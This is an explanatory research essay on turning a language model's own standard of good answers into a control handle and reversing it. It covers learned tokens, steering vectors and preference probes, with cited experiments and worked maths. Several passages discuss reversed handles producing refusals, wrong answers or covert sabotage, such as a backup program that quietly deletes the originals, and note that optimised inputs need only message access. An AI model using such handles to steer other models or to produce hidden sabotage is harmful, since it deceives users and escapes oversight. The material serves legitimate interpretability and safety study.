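# Turning a language model's own standard of good and bad into a control handle, and reversing it

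## What it means to extract a standard and to reverse it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can also rate an answer from one to five when asked, and when a user offers it two tasks, it picks some kinds of task far more often than others. A model's evaluative standard is whatever makes it score one answer above another or choose one option over another. Using this term doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

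Researchers have turned such judgments into handles. A handle is a small object that changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. It may be a learned word, a new vocabulary item whose internal numbers researchers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It may be a direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers add as the model writes. Or it may be an optimised input, which a search procedure alters step by step until the model prefers it to the alternatives.

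Once a control handle for "good" exists, the obvious experiment is to reverse it. The expected result is less clear, because there are several ways to reverse the handle and a good answer has several plausible opposites.

### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an ID number. A lookup table then turns each ID into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning and grammar. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, "cat" might become token 1777 and then a list that starts with 0.41. The list passes through a stack of layers that each add information from the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The model converts the last layer's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary,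 picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

Here h is the activation, attention is the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and the MLP is the part that transforms each token's list separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this total, researchers can steer the model by adding their own list, and every later layer then works on the sum.

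### Reading a direction and pushing along it

An activation with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, properties of text such as sentiment correspond to directions in that space. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some properties and has plenty of evidence. The strong form covers all or nearly all properties, and Braun judges it almost certainly false for today's architecture. Barez and colleagues also cite properties that spread across several interacting subspaces. A direction for "good by the model's own standard" may therefore not exist, and researchers have to look for it in each model.

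One way to look is with a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's entries that researchers fit to predict some quantity:

prediction = w · h + b

The vector w holds one weight per entry, and b is a constant. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations carry information about the quantity, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may have detected something correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech.

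A steering vector gets closer to a test of use, because it intervenes. The commonest recipe takes the mean activation over preferred examples and subtracts the mean over unpreferred ones:

v = mean(h, preferred) − mean(h, unpreferred)

While the model is writing, researchers replace h with h + c·v at a chosen layer, where c sets the strength. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used only one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's, scaled the result and added it at one layer. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The later method, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) follows, averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token position.

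The effects of steering vary from one input to the next and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Braun tested the averaged version on 36 sets of two-choice questions and found it more reliable where the individual differences between examples pointed the same way. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares several ways of extracting a direction from one large model and reports that the direction that was easiest to decode was not the one that changed behaviour most.

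### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and the model rated four answers. The two it rated good have activations (4, 3) and (2, 1), with mean (3, 2). The two it rated bad have activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0), with mean (0, 1). The steering vector v is the good mean minus the bad mean, or (3, 1). Multiplying any activation by v, entry by entry, and summing the results gives its position along the good-to-bad line. The example continues with a new activation at (1, 1) and c equal to 1.

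| Activation | Coordinates | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | (4, 3) and (2, 1) | 15 and 7 |
| Bad answers | (1, 2) and (−1, 0) | 5 and −3 |
| New activation | (1, 1) | 4 |
| New activation plus v | (4, 2) | 14 |
| New activation minus v | (−2, 0) | −6 |

Adding v moves the new activation in among those of the good answers. Subtracting v moves it past that of the worse of the two bad answers, into a region with no examples. Neither move guarantees anything about what the model will write next.

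Subtracting the direction v is also different from erasing it. Erasing removes only the part of the activation that lies along v, which here leaves (−0.2, 0.6), at position 0. Subtracting can continue past 0 to negative values. Barez and colleagues describe erasure as a test of whether a model depends on some piece of information.

The result also depends on what the good examples are compared with. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that "This film is wonderful" differs from "This film is awful" in one way and from "This film lasts two hours" in another. The second sentence makes the opposite judgment, while the third makes no judgment. In the toy example, suppose neutral answers had a mean of (2, −1). Good minus neutral would then be (1, 3), about 53 degrees away from (3, 1). Both vectors could fairly be labeled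 "good", but subtracting (1, 3) would move the new activation to (0, −2) instead of (−2, 0).

### Whose standard, and a standard of what

In the love-and-hate experiment, people picked the words, so they decided what the direction was supposed to mean. A handle on the model's own standard has to come from the model's judgments instead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, distinguish the concepts people want to teach a machine from the concepts it already has, and argue that the two can differ even when they share an English word. They trained a new word to stand for the model's idea of a good answer, using scores the model gave its own answers.

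The other source of a standard is the model's choices. A revealed preference is one that researchers infer from what a model picks, not from what it says it values. From many picks, they can compute a utility for each option, a number fitted so that the differences between options predict choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to these utilities and used its weights as their preference vector.

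A direction fitted to people's labels can still reflect the model's own view of the answers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied directions that researchers had fitted to labels such as "correct" and "wrong", and found that they largely followed how probable the model considered each answer. In one model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers actually favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong and the vector's sign had not changed. A direction for "good" could likewise track what the model was already likely to say. This could happen even if the labels came from the model, since it may well score its likeliest answers highly.

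A direction may capture an evaluative representation or a descriptive one. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, such as how good an ice cream is. A descriptive representation encodes a property of the thing itself, such as how cold the ice cream is. To tell them apart, researchers keep the object the same, change what the model prefers, and check whether the readout changes. One way to change the model's preferences is to change its persona, the character it is playing, which by default is a helpful assistant.

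The distinction between a standard and the traits that happen to accompany it matters when we reverse the standard. Reversing "cold" gives warm ice cream, from which we learn little about bad ice cream in general. If a model's top-rated answers also happen to be its longest, part of the "good" direction is length, and subtracting that direction will shorten answers, whatever else it does.

### Four ways to reverse a handle

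In *verbal negation*, a user asks for an answer that is "not" good, using the learned word in place of "good", and the model's ordinary handling of "not" reverses the standard. *Sign reversal* subtracts a steering vector instead of adding it. *Label reversal* trains a handle on the answers the model scored worst. *Objective reversal* applies to optimised inputs and searches for what the model prefers least instead of most.

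For a mean-difference vector, label reversal and sign reversal are the same operation, because swapping the preferred and unpreferred groups in the formula gives exactly −v. Learned words have no such guarantee. A second word is trained separately, and its embedding affects the output only through many nonlinear layers, so there is no reason for it to equal the first embedding with the signs flipped. Verbal negation depends on what the model has learned from human prose, where "not good" can mean mediocre as easily as terrible. Objective reversal is even less closely tied to the others, because knowing what maximizes an objective does not help find what minimizes it.

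Training can also determine what "opposite" means without anyone deliberately choosing the meaning. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for concepts such as flattery, using flattering answers as examples to imitate and the model's default answers as examples to avoid. In a variant, they added prompts that asked for a "not" flattering answer or the "opposite" of one, and for these prompts the default answers became the ones to imitate and the flattering answers the ones to avoid. The opposite of a flattering answer therefore became an ordinary answer rather than an insult. They scored negation by how far the concept was absent, so a high score means that the flattery is gone but is not evidence of hostility. Across five concepts, words trained without negated prompts averaged 76%, and words trained with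 them averaged about 90%.

Sign reversal has the same ambiguity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a negative coefficient as a way to suppress a trait, which is weaker than producing its opposite. *PERSONA* (2026) also found suppression in its experiments. Traits that training already favours, such as dependability, started near their ceiling, which left little room to increase them by adding the vector but plenty of room to decrease them by subtracting it.

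### Three candidates for the opposite of a good answer

Suppose a user asks for a program that backs up some files. A good answer is a program that works. Its opposite could be a refusal, an incompetent answer such as a program that crashes, or a malicious answer such as a program that runs without errors but deletes the originals.

Writing the malicious program takes as much skill as writing the good one, and perhaps more, since it has to look right. A handle that lowered the model's skill and goodwill together would make sabotage less likely to succeed. A malicious program that looks right is also harder to notice than a refusal or a crash.

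Refusals and wrong answers are separate targets for training. In the study that covered flattery, Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on refusals with invented excuses and another on factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. On a ten-point scale for each behaviour, the refusal word closed 95% of the gap between the model's default score and that of the training examples, and the wrong-answer word closed 103%. The distinction was less clear when they asked the model what the wrong-answer word meant, because it described such answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

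A model can also take on a malicious character. The model that Gilg and colleagues studied preferred harmful tasks when a prompt gave it an "evil" persona. This does not show that reversing the handle would produce the same character.

The effect of reversing a model's standard depends heavily on which answers the model ranked lowest. When Hewitt and colleagues had a model score its own answers to build the word for "good", refusals often came last. A model trained to be helpful probably writes very little sabotage when researchers sample its ordinary answers, so a handle built from the low-scoring ones would be based on many unhelpful answers and almost no malicious ones.

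This is why a striking output from a reversed handle is hard to interpret. It might show what the model ranks lowest, or only what the model produces without the usual pull towards a good answer, or the effect of pushing activations to values they don't normally take. The experiments first have to establish what a reversed handle shows.

Researchers also have to establish whether the handle captures coherent values. A real standard should hold across topics and wordings, and if it changes under a new persona, the model's choices should change to match. A handle that captures only habits about length, tone and likely answers could still score well on a narrow test.

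The harm a reversed handle allows depends on which of the three opposites it produces, how reliably it does so, and who can use it. Adding a vector requires access to a model's activations, and installing a new word requires access to its embedding table, but an optimised input may require only the ability to send the model a message.

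## Experiments with a learned word for "good"

The most literal way to extract a model's standard is to have the model grade its own answers, then teach it a word for the kind of answer it grades highly. Hewitt and colleagues did this in early 2025 with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. A user could then combine the word with ordinary English. For example, if Gemma's standard for a good answer differed from the human one only in length, the user could ask for an answer that was "good" in Gemma's sense but short.

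### How the training worked

The data came from 50 instructions in LIMA, a public collection of requests on many subjects. Gemma answered each instruction seven times. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it each answer and asked it to discuss the quality and give a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. The researchers dropped any instruction whose seven answers all got the same score, which left at most 50 pairs for training.

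One of the instructions asked why the stock market wasn't "dropping like a stone" despite all the bad news. Gemma gave a 3 to an answer that called the premise incorrect, and a 4 to a longer one that said correlation isn't causation and listed other factors that move markets.

The researchers added "Give me a response you think is good" to each instruction, replacing "good" with a new word added to Gemma's vocabulary. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "Ensure". Training changed only the new word's embedding, so Gemma behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

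The training objective builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard formula for learning from pairs of answers. Its loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more than it did at the start:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(chosen) / p(rejected)) − log(p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer with the current embedding, and p₀ is the probability before training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, which Hewitt and colleagues set to 0.2. DPO has a known weakness: the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. This happened in their early runs, and the model's text degenerated. They therefore used a variant called APO-up, which adds a second term that rewards making the chosen answer likelier than it was at the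 start:

extra term = −log σ(β · log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)))

Both this paper and its follow-up print the first formula with a plus sign where the standard form has a minus. The plus is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a gain "relative to the original likelihood ratio", which requires subtraction. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) uses the same loss with a minus sign.

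The sign would matter if the code had followed the printed formula. Suppose the chosen answer starts out e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the rejected one. With the minus sign, the bracket starts at 0 and the pair affects the embedding with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. With the plus sign, the bracket starts at 20 and the weight falls to about 0.02. Training would then depend almost entirely on pairs in which Gemma's scores disagreed with its own probabilities.

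The training was also light. With the standard sign, the two loss terms together start at about 1.39, and the researchers stopped once the loss had fallen by 0.2. If both terms fell equally, the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's had roughly tripled. That is a small change, because the probabilities of answers that can run to hundreds of words often differ by many orders of magnitude.

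### The recipe and the refusal

The researchers asked for responses that were "extremely good" or "extremely not good", using the learned word for "good" in both prompts. The training prompts had contained neither "extremely" nor "not". They generated 50 samples with each wording and had Gemma score them. The "extremely good" responses averaged 3.8 and the "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2.

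They also printed one pair of responses to a request for a tiramisu recipe. The "extremely good" response was an effusive "Classic Tiramisu Recipe", though it listed 250 grams of ladyfingers among the ingredients for the ladyfingers. The "extremely not good" response was a refusal that began "I am unable to provide recipes that are unsafe or inappropriate".

Hewitt and colleagues take the refusal as a sign that Gemma correctly interpreted the negated word and gave an answer that was bad by its own standard. Since refusals often scored lowest, they would have been common among the rejected answers. Training made the word steer Gemma away from refusals, and adding "not" reversed this.

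Another explanation is that Gemma may have interpreted "extremely not good" as a request for something harmful and declined, as its safety training would lead it to do. Gemma's refusal mentions "hazardous ingredients", as if the user had asked for a dangerous recipe. Scores would be low under both explanations, because Gemma gives refusals low scores whatever their cause. Asking for an "extremely not good" answer to an arithmetic problem could distinguish the two, because a bad answer would be wrong but harmless.

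Either way, the result was the mildest of the three opposites of a good answer. Gemma did not write a recipe that would make someone ill. Its standard also differs from a human one. Hewitt and colleagues report that Gemma gave low scores to answers that refused to answer or disputed a question's premise, even when doing so was warranted. Reversing this standard would therefore sometimes produce answers that people would prefer.

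### What the difference in scores shows

The gap of 0.6 points is probably not chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a standard error of 0.2, a third of the gap. The cause is less clear. Gemma has a strong bias towards giving a 4, so an average of 3.8 could mean that four-fifths of the answers got a 4 and the rest a 3. An average of 3.2 could reflect a general decline in quality, with most answers dropping to a 3, or occasional refusals, with 40% of the answers being refusals that got a 2 and the rest still getting a 4.

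The bias also affects the training data. If Gemma gave a 4 to 90% of its answers, all seven answers to an instruction would get a 4 nearly half the time, and the instruction would drop out of the data. The remaining pairs would overrepresent the kinds of answer that Gemma tends to give a different score, such as refusals.

Gemma wrote the answers, supplied the training scores and judged the test. Using one model for all three is partly justified, because the aim was to capture Gemma's own standard. Models tend to favour their own writing, but Gemma wrote both sets of answers, so this tendency alone can't explain the gap. The word was trained to raise Gemma's score, and it did so relative to its negation. With Gemma also judging the test, this shows that the training worked, but not that the score reflects a wider standard.

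The experiment also compares the word only with its negation. Several further comparisons would help to interpret the result.

| Missing comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The same requests with no added sentence | Whether "extremely good" raises scores at all, or "extremely not good" accounts for the whole gap |
| The ordinary words "good" and "not good" | Whether the learned word adds anything to plain English |
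| A new word left at its starting embedding | Whether the training matters, or any strange word after "not" can draw a refusal |
| A word trained on shuffled scores | Whether the effect depends on Gemma's judgments or on seeing its own answers again |
| Gemma's choices between pairs of answers | Whether the word captures more than a habit of scoring from 1 to 5 |
| A human or a different model as judge | Whether anyone else would notice the difference |

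The ordinary words are the most important of these, because Gemma has already learned what "good" means and may respond to the English phrase "extremely not good" with the same refusal.

### Later experiments that included the controls

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, compared a learned word with its plain equivalent. They trained a word for "hallucinations", meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, on 20 paragraphs of definitions, with Llama 3.1 8B frozen. They then asked the model 1,000 factual questions. With no special instruction, it gave invented answers to 28.7% of them. Telling it to generate the learned word raised the rate to 31.2%, and telling it not to generate the word lowered the rate to 21.9%.

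Although negating the learned word lowered the hallucination rate, the plain English instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" lowered it further, to 19.1%. The reduction from negating the word also came mostly from the model declining to answer. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 46.2% to 60.5%, and correct answers fell from 25.1% to 17.6%.

The plain word did worse in the second experiment, which tested recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence with the mistakes corrected but doesn't point them out. When the learner's sentence contained a mistake, the learned word produced a recast 62.3% of the time and the plain word "recasting" only 16.7%, because the plain word mostly led the model to point out the error. A learned word may therefore help most when the model often misinterprets the ordinary term. "Good" is a very familiar word,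 which makes the missing comparison in the Gemma experiment more worrying.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, included untrained words as controls. Their method is meant to let a model learn from flawed examples without picking up the flaw. They first train a new word on about a thousand matched pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair has an unwanted trait, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, and the other does not. They then fine-tune the model on the reckless examples with the word as a label, so the model ties the recklessness to the word. Finally, they delete the word so users can no longer type it.

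One control skipped the first step and used a word that still had the embedding of "thing". Users of that model could bring the reckless advice back by typing a look-alike of the deleted word. With the trained word, the most effective of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score on sports and finance by at most 0.02 over the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the embedding therefore gave the word something that the placeholder lacked. The result concerns traits that people defined, and the method failed on flattery-like agreement and on harassment, so it doesn't settle what a word for "good" would contain.

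### Seven more words, and asking the model what they mean

The follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning*, used a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and concepts that are easier to check. Hewitt and colleagues told a stronger model to write answers that fit each concept, for instance by flattering the user as much as possible. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. The words represent standards that people chose, so these experiments test the method and not Gemma's own judgment.

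The paper also introduced self-verbalisation, a way to ask a model what a learned word means. The simplest version asks for synonyms. A longer version asks the model twelve questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and has another model condense the replies into a single instruction. Since a model can make up a definition, the researchers ran a plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the learned word in the prompt with the synonym or the instruction and measured whether this produced the same behaviour. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples each version closed.

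| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The idea came by accident, when the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word. Its reply included an invented etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and a list of synonyms that included "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect carried over to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but look unrelated to people. The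 label may be too strong here, since a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should be sparse.

Most synonyms had a much weaker effect than the learned word, and many seem to describe the word its embedding started from. The learned word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "identical". The one for using "like" began as "single", and Gemma described it as "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in models that handle both images and text. When asked directly about a learned token, these models usually described the closest ordinary token, which tended to be the one training had started from.

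The long descriptions did better, but their scores can overstate how well they capture a word's meaning. The twelve replies often display the behaviour as well as describing it, so the model that condenses them can copy what it sees. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where the replies were full of the word. A description can also score about as well as the word while meaning something different. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, by calling for random words and strings of characters, a different kind of failure from the errors in the training examples.

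A separately trained translator may work better than questioning the model. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), about 84% of the translator's descriptions of learned prompts did at least as well as a generic prompt when used as prompts themselves, compared with 47% for an earlier method. Only a quarter matched or beat the true task description. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the neologism work, nobody has yet characterised when models can describe what they have learned.

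None of the seven words stands for "good". The closest is a word from another experiment in the follow-up, which stands for answers that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable than a reference answer. This standard comes from a model, and people would struggle to put it into words. Gemma's answers met it 67% of the time with the learned word, but only 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. However, 63% of the answers to the request with the learned word were also short, although the request hadn't mentioned length. A word for "good" could easily pick up another trait in the same way, and a plug-in evaluation of its description might have revealed which one.

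### What "not" does to a learned word

The follow-up's negation scores are easy to misread because they measure only how far a trait is absent. Each is 100 minus the concept score, which is 0 for Gemma's default behaviour and 100 for the training examples. If Gemma ignored a request for a "not flattering" answer and responded as usual, it would score 0 for flattery and therefore 100 for negation.

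The 76% average for words trained without negated prompts is therefore lower than the model would have scored by ignoring the words. On average, roughly a quarter of a word's effect remained when the prompt negated it. Words trained with negated prompts scored 89%, or 91% with a penalty that kept the embedding from growing too large, but their training had included both negated phrasings used in the test. Only the 76% comes from words that, like the word for "good", were never negated in training.

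The tiramisu refusal is only one example, but it is better evidence of reversal in one respect. Gemma normally gives a recipe when asked for one, so ignoring the learned word could not have produced the refusal.

Even with ordinary words, models handle negation unreliably. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models short prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked which of two continuations each model favoured. Accuracy was above 91% without the negation and between 45% and 58% with it. The "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but later layers often overrode that shift by promoting an associated word such as "frog".

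Inside two of these models, Zhou and colleagues found one process that suppresses the negated concept and another, which matters more, that constructs a replacement, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid" or "liquid". Suppressing the concept behind a learned word would leave an ordinary answer, while constructing a replacement would require an opposite that the model can already represent. In the Gemma experiment, a refusal may have been the nearest opposite available.

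Negation can also suppress behaviour it wasn't meant to. When Sastre and Rosá told their model to avoid recasting faulty sentences, recasts fell only slightly, from 23.3% to 20.5%, while explicit corrections, which the instruction hadn't ruled out, fell from 23.7% to 7.9%. Negation can also fail altogether. Africa and Holmes cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that a prompt that resembles the training prompt can trigger the trained behaviour even when it means the opposite.

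Park and colleagues offer a hint that a learned word can have a real opposite. They trained a word for child-friendly explanations on Mistral 7B, with highly technical answers as the rejected examples. When asked to explain how computers process language, the model gave a simple answer for the word, a standard one for "not" plus the word, and a long technical one for "anti-" plus the word. In this example, the only one they give, "not" removed the style and "anti-" reversed it, as one would hope. The rejected answers probably helped, because they showed the model what the opposite style looked like. Gemma's word for "good" had rejected answers too, but many of them were refusals.

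Research suggests that ordinary English connectives are part of the difficulty of combining learned words. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained one token for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. They then trained another token to mean "and", and tested it on Qwen3 8B with pairs of behaviours, at least one of which had not been used in training that token. The model met both requirements 76.9% of the time with the learned "and", 66.4% with the ordinary word "and" between the same two tokens, and 71.8% with written instructions and no learned tokens. The advantage of the learned tokens varies by model, and on Gemma 3 4B written instructions did slightly better.

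If "and" joins learned words imperfectly, "not" may well reverse them imperfectly too. Researchers could train a dedicated "not" in a similar way, but they would first have to decide whether its training examples should show the absence of a behaviour or the opposite behaviour.

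## Experiments with a direction fitted to the model's choices

Gemma 2B rated so many of its own answers 4 out of 5 that the scores barely showed which ones it favoured. Asking a model to choose between two tasks avoids this problem, because it has to pick one. Gilg and colleagues collected such choices from two larger open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, and fitted their preference vector to the results. They then added and subtracted the vector while the models were running.

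### From choices to utilities

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that bring two values into conflict. Each trial put two tasks in one prompt. According to Gilg's earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the prompt contained instructions for the model to choose one task, begin its reply with "Task A" or "Task B", and complete the chosen task.

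The method for turning these picks into one number per task comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, with options such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence for good and bad states in language models, cautions that utilities fitted to such answers may capture only how a model reports preferences. Gilg's prompt goes a little beyond reported preferences because the model has to carry out the task it names, but showing what produces the choice still requires work on the activations.

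Mazeika and colleagues assume that an option's utility varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In this Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2, y has a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 1. The means differ by 1, and the square root of the summed variances is about 1.41, so z is 1 divided by 1.41, or about 0.71. Since Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, the model should pick x roughly three times in four.

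Means of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same answer, because only the difference between them matters. The utilities rank tasks from more to less preferred, but no value, including zero, marks the point where liking turns into disliking. Subtracting a vector fitted to these utilities therefore pushes towards "less preferred", which is not necessarily "disliked".

Researchers observe only the picks, so they infer the utilities by maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that give the observed picks the highest combined probability. If a model picked x over y in 76 of 100 trials, and there were no other data, the best-fitting gap would be 1 (with both variances still at 1). If the model also picked y over a third task, z, in 76 of 100 trials, x should lead z by 2, and the formula predicts that the model will pick x over z 92% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities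 would fit all three results, which is one sign of incoherent values. Maximum likelihood would then give the utilities that fit best overall.

Models that are indifferent between two options often choose by label, favouring either A or B. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks A is scored as evenly split. They also compare only selected pairs, since 6,000 tasks form about 18 million pairs and the result of comparing a favourite with a least favourite is predictable. Their procedure fits utilities to a random starting set of pairs, then repeatedly adds pairs of tasks that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. In Gilg's earlier report, utilities fitted to about 15 comparisons per task correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs. Gemma's favourite topics were mathematics and fiction, and it strongly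 avoided harmful requests.

### From utilities to a direction

To fit the vector, Gilg and colleagues showed the model each task on its own, not as part of a pair. They recorded the activation at the marker that closes the user's message, where the model has processed the whole task but written nothing. They then used ridge regression to predict each task's utility from its activation h. This method finds the weights w (the preference vector) and the constant b that make the following total as small as possible:

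total = Σ (utility − w · h − b)² + α · |w|²

The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights, with α setting its strength. The penalty is necessary because a Gemma activation has 5,376 entries and the researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks. With more weights than examples, an unpenalised probe could reproduce every training utility exactly and still fail on new tasks.

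The researchers tested the probe on 1,000 other tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. Its predictions correlated with those utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872.

If a model likes mathematics, a probe that responds only to mathematical language will predict many of its choices. The test on new topics partly addresses this problem. Gilg and colleagues also fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. The encoder processes the content of the task but has no access to Gemma's activations. For both models, probes fitted to the model's own activations predicted choices better than the encoder probe did, by a wider margin on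 new topics.

The content of a task still predicts a good deal about the model's choices. A small encoder, the first baseline, reached a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for an early version of the probe. In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was too weak for a fair comparison. According to the reply, a much larger encoder came close to the 0.63 that the probe achieved on Gemma before its training as an assistant. Squaring the correlations shows that the assistant's activations account for about two-thirds of the variation, and the larger encoder for a little under 40%.

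The 0.63 also shows that the model contains information about the assistant's later preferences before it becomes an assistant, though it may not use that information yet. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, planted positive and negative activation patterns and found that they barely influenced a base model's later choices, and that preference training made the influence appear.

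The direction also depends on the mix of tasks. Gilg and colleagues repeated the fit five times, leaving out a different collection of tasks each time. Leaving out the harmful requests turned the vector by only about 16 degrees, but leaving out the everyday instructions turned it by about 45 degrees, even though the utilities of the remaining tasks barely changed. Two researchers with different task collections could therefore subtract noticeably different vectors from the same model.

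### Changing the preference while the task stays the same

To check whether the vector is evaluative, the researchers added prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured the change in how often the model chose each task and in the task's probe score. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

They then set preferences against each other, for instance by giving a model that "hates" cheese a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how the model should weigh its liking for mathematics against its new dislike, but the probe score still correlated with the model's choices at 0.86. In a finer test, they wrote ten-sentence biographies in two versions that differed only in one sentence, which said the character either loved or disliked some subject. They compared the scores of 50 tasks under the two versions.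 The task that matched the altered sentence showed the largest rise in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

These tests rule out a probe that responds only to the task. They are weaker evidence against a probe that responds to the task and the wording of the prompt together, because "hate cheese" followed by a task about cheese is a pattern in the text as well as a change in preference. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

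The vector also separates true statements from false ones, although its training data had no labels for truth. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. The difference reversed to −1.84 when a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar. Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence of a general sense of "good" that applies to statements as well as tasks. The separation could also reflect the probability the model assigns to each statement, as Yu and colleagues found for directions fitted to "correct" and "wrong". A model normally assigns higher probability to true statements, and a model playing a liar should assign higher probability to false ones, so the reversal fits both explanations.

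### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers returned to pairs of tasks. At layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers, they added the vector to the activations of one task's tokens (the "steered" task) and subtracted it from the activations of the other's. As the vector's strength went from −6% to +6% of an activation's average length, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign.

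These two figures are nearly the same result, because pushing task A down also pushes task B up. Steering only one task separates the two effects, and it moved choices about half as far. On pairs of benign tasks, almost all of the movement came from subtracting the vector, which made Gemma avoid the steered task. Adding the vector left the choice close to even. Gilg and colleagues suggest that benign tasks already rank so high that there is little room to raise them. When at least one task was harmful, adding and subtracting moved choices by similar amounts.

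They adopted the 6% limit after seeing the results on the 150 test pairs, and 38 of those pairs included a task from the earlier calibration run. They therefore describe the range as exploratory. Neither detail is likely to explain a swing from 1% to 99%, but the exact figures may overstate the effect somewhat.

The choice of layer matters far more. Steering worked between about layers 17 and 26, but the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. The earlier report used a direction from layer 31, which shifted choices between closely matched tasks by only about 17%, so the change of layer probably explains much of the improvement.

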